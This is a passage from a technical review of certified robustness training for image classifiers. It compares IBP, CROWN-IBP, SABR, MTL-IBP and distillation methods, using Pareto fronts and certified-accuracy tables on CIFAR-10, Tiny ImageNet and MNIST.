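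The trained networks also fail certification on many of the same images. At 8/255, none of the six networks could be certified on 5,206 of the 10,000 test images, compared with an expected 766 if their failures were independent. All six were certified on 2,268 images, compared with an expected 18. Mao and colleagues infer that some images are intrinsically harder, and suggest ordering the training images by difficulty. This overlap also fits the small differences in certified accuracy at this radius, since methods that certify largely the same images will have similar totals.

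Their measurements of propagation tightness, which is how close interval bounds are to exact, also support the view that IBP over-regularises networks. At small radii, the ranking of methods by certified accuracy was the exact reverse of their ranking by tightness, and the best networks had very loose interval bounds. At large radii there was no such pattern, and networks with similar tightness differed noticeably in certified accuracy.

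### Comparing whole trade-offs

CTBENCH chose settings for certified accuracy alone, and standard accuracy sometimes fell. At 2/255, SABR's certified accuracy rose from 62.84% to 63.61% while its standard accuracy fell from 79.24% to 77.86%, so neither network is better on both measures. Comparisons between methods therefore depend on which point along this trade-off each paper reports.

Kaulen and colleagues compare Pareto fronts instead. A network is on a method's Pareto front if no other network found for that method is at least as good in both standard and certified accuracy and better in one. They searched for these fronts with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose what to try next:

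1. Train networks with ten random configurations and measure both accuracies.
2. Fit two statistical models (Gaussian processes) that predict each accuracy from the settings and estimate how uncertain the prediction is.
3. Choose the configuration with the largest expected increase in the area under the current front, train it, and add its result to the data.
4. Stop after 100 configurations. Run the whole search three times from different random starts and merge the fronts.

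The search jointly tunes the learning rate, the optimiser, the regularisation, the length of each training phase, the training radius, the strength of the attack and each method's own parameters. It excludes regions of little interest, for example networks with less than 60% standard or 40% certified accuracy at 2/255.

Running branch and bound on 300 networks per method would take too long, so Kaulen and colleagues measure certified accuracy with IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN during the search. They then remove near-duplicates from the networks that end up on the front and run a complete verifier, α,β-CROWN, only on those that remain.

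The table shows the two ends of each front, again with standard accuracy before certified accuracy.

| Dataset and ε | Method | Highest standard accuracy | Highest certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 75.26% / 54.29% | 69.18% / 55.99% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 79.49% / 54.13% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
| | SABR | 83.10% / 60.03% | 79.90% / 64.49% |
| | MTL-IBP | 81.54% / 62.82% | 79.10% / 64.61% |
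| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 62.20% / 28.33% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 61.43% / 28.72% | 49.73% / 34.78% |
| | SABR | 59.12% / 28.68% | 54.93% / 34.96% |
| | MTL-IBP | 58.82% / 32.55% | 51.87% / 35.74% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 34.24% / 20.79% | 31.92% / 21.82% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 32.38% / 20.71% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
| | SABR | 42.27% / 23.13% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
| | MTL-IBP | 39.80% / 30.45% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

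#### Where the newer methods lead

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on Tiny ImageNet, only SABR and MTL-IBP have networks on the combined front of all four methods. SABR is stronger when standard accuracy matters most. One of its networks reaches 81.96% standard and 64.11% certified accuracy at 2/255, both higher than for the MTL-IBP network with the highest standard accuracy. MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy, leading SABR by only 0.12 percentage points at 2/255 and by 1.8 points on Tiny ImageNet.

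At 8/255, all four methods contribute. IBP, the oldest, has the highest standard accuracy in the range searched, 62.20%, and certifies about as many images as SABR does at a standard accuracy of 59.12%. MTL-IBP certifies the most images, but only 39 more than IBP. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, IBP reaches 94.00%, slightly above the best figures for SABR and MTL-IBP. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled and that researchers should treat small reported gains on MNIST with caution.

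The paper's abstract describes earlier advances as less pronounced than people had assumed. This is accurate for large radii, but the results at small radii are mixed. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best newer method's lead over CROWN-IBP in certified accuracy fell from 7.3 points in CTBENCH to 3.7 in this paper. The lead over IBP, which CTBENCH had already reduced from 10.4 points to 8.4, is 8.6 in this paper. On Tiny ImageNet, the lead over CROWN-IBP rose from 5.6 points in CTBENCH to 8.5, and the lead over IBP rose from 7.9 to 8.9.

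CROWN-IBP improved the most on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, one of its networks matches the 57.11% certified accuracy from CTBENCH but has a standard accuracy of 77.69%, up from 67.60%. In a summary for ICML, Kaulen and colleagues write that poor settings had led people to underestimate the older methods in particular.

#### What the best settings have in common

The chosen settings again depend strongly on the radius. At 2/255, the MTL-IBP networks in the samples Kaulen and colleagues list have an α of 0.001 or 0.002, and the sides of SABR's boxes are only 1% to 3% as long as the ball's. At 8/255, α is between 0.2 and 0.5, and the boxes' sides are 30% to 50% as long as the ball's. For CROWN-IBP, the best networks at 2/255 keep most of the weight on the linear relaxation until the end of training, while those at 8/255 shift it almost entirely to intervals.

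On Tiny ImageNet, the best α is about 0.001, the smallest value the search allowed, so a smaller one might do better. The 0.05 that CTBENCH chose is much larger, and lowering α this far appears to make verification much slower. Verifying CTBENCH's MTL-IBP network, which certified 27.73% of images, took about 1.4 hours. The network that certified 30.67% is one of two that took an average of 104 hours each to verify, on a faster card but with a different verifier.

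#### How far to trust the fronts

Like most earlier researchers in this field, Kaulen and colleagues chose settings by their accuracy on the test images, which favours settings that happen to suit those images. To measure the effect, they repeated the CIFAR-10 searches, tuning on a held-out fifth of the training images and using the test images only for the final evaluation. Every resulting front was worse than the original at 2/255, and almost every one was worse at 8/255. Having fewer images to train on may explain part of the drop, but published accuracies in this field are probably somewhat too high.

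The search trains each configuration once, so lucky runs are more likely to reach the front. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds, the standard deviation was as high as half a percentage point. They therefore treat smaller differences as insignificant, and MTL-IBP's leads in certified accuracy over SABR at 2/255 and over IBP at 8/255 are both below that threshold.

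The fast check used during the search is a subtler problem. Among the networks on the fronts, its rankings agreed well with those from branch and bound for IBP, but much less well for MTL-IBP at 2/255 (a rank correlation of 0.33) and SABR on Tiny ImageNet (0.39). These networks depend most on branch and bound. The search may have discarded some that would have done well under complete verification, so the newer methods' true fronts could be better than those reported.

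### Learning from a robust teacher

Two papers from 2026 try to recover more of the accuracy of adversarially trained networks through distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. In both, the teacher is trained with PGD and has the same architecture as the student. It is accurate and withstands attacks well, but it is much harder to certify than the student. On each dataset's first 500 test images, De Palma could certify the CIFAR-10 teachers on at most 1.2% and the Tiny ImageNet teacher on 17.4%, compared with 32.6% for its student.

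De Palma matches features, meaning the activations just before the last affine layer. The method, CC-Dist, adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss. Let tᵢ be the teacher's i-th feature on the unperturbed image. For the student, CC-Dist takes the feature at the attack point and mixes it with the feature's lower and upper interval bounds, using weights 1 − α and α, which gives two numbers lᵢ and uᵢ. The penalty is proportional to

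Σ max{(lᵢ − tᵢ)², (uᵢ − tᵢ)²}.

At α = 0, the penalty is the squared distance between the student's features under attack and the teacher's features, and at α = 1 it is an upper bound on that distance over the whole ball. It therefore ranges from an attack to an interval bound, as does the loss it accompanies.

| Dataset and ε | CC-IBP: standard / certified | CC-Dist: standard / certified |
|---|---|---|
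| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% / 63.51% | 81.59% / 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% / 34.89% | 55.18% / 35.05% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% / 26.45% | 43.86% / 27.61% |
| ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, 1/255 | 26.41% / 13.56% | 28.62% / 14.12% |

These are averages over six runs. Every improvement is statistically clear except the one in certified accuracy at 8/255. Similar penalties also raised the standard accuracy of SABR and MTL-IBP at small radii but made no clear difference at 8/255. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at that radius, since SortNet does much better there. The teacher has to be robust, because teachers with ordinary training produced worse students.

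Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, match the outputs instead. Their loss, AD-CERT, is MTL-IBP with a different attack term. This term compares the student's prediction at the attack point with the teacher's class probabilities on the unperturbed image, rather than with the correct label. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

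This gives the attack term a finite target margin. With ordinary labels, cross-entropy keeps falling as the margin grows. But if a teacher gives "cat" a probability of 90% and "dog" 5%, the best margin between the two is log(0.90/0.05), or about 2.9, and the loss rises again beyond it. Melis and colleagues suggest that this finite target makes the objective smoother.

AD-CERT certified 65.08% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 with a standard accuracy of 79.21%, and 35.84% at 8/255 with a standard accuracy of 53.69%. On Tiny ImageNet, it certified 28.19% of images with a standard accuracy of 40.06%.

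Melis and colleagues also trained CC-Dist in their own setup, with the same teacher and settings as AD-CERT. In that comparison, CC-Dist certified 59.80% of images at 2/255 and AD-CERT certified 65.20%. On Tiny ImageNet, CC-Dist certified 23.57% and AD-CERT certified 27.68%. But 59.80% is more than four points below the average in the paper that introduced CC-Dist, so the comparison probably puts that method at a disadvantage. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that further tuning could narrow the gap. In each paper's own results at 2/255, AD-CERT certifies slightly more images, but CC-Dist's standard accuracy is more than two points higher.

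Neither method is clearly ahead of well-tuned training without a teacher. The SABR network mentioned above, with 81.96% standard and 64.11% certified accuracy at 2/255, is very close to CC-Dist's average. On Tiny ImageNet, the best MTL-IBP network from the Pareto search certifies 2.5 points more than AD-CERT, with almost the same standard accuracy. Melis and colleagues omit that result and compare against the lower CTBENCH figure for MTL-IBP. However, the Pareto results have the advantage of being the best of 300 configurations, chosen on the test images, while CC-Dist's are averages. A fair test would run the same search on the distillation losses.

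### The highest certified accuracies

For each dataset and radius, the table lists the highest certified accuracy among the results above, including SortNet's. The CC-Dist values are averages over runs, while the others each come from a single network.

| Dataset | ε | Method | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | AD-CERT | 99.25% | 98.53% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | IBP, Pareto search | 98.52% | 94.00% |
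| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU networks only | 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | MTL-IBP, Pareto search | 39.75% | 30.67% |
| ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels | 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.62% | 14.12% |

Some of the leads are tiny. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, IBP is two images ahead of AD-CERT.

Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, gives certificates that hold with high probability rather than with certainty. Its best results for ℓ∞ perturbations are lower. Mao and colleagues quote 2024 figures of 51.98% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 14.57% at 8/255.

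Certified networks still withstand fewer attacks than adversarially trained ones, but the gap varies. On Tiny ImageNet, a PGD-trained CNN7 network withstood attacks on 33.16% of images, only 2.5 points above the best certified accuracy of an MTL-IBP network. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding gap is about seven points at both radii, if the comparison at 8/255 uses a stronger form of adversarial training and excludes SortNet.

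Larger networks and images widen the gap. De Palma and colleagues cite an adversarially trained network that withstood attacks on 57.70% of full ImageNet photographs at 4/255, whereas CC-Dist certifies 14.12% of the reduced photographs at 1/255. Certified training has used much the same architecture since 2021. Most of the ReLU results above come from CNN7, which has more than ten million weights. To limit computation on the reduced ImageNet photographs, De Palma and colleagues ran branch and bound only on networks trained with α of at least 0.05, although they suspect that smaller values would give better trade-offs.
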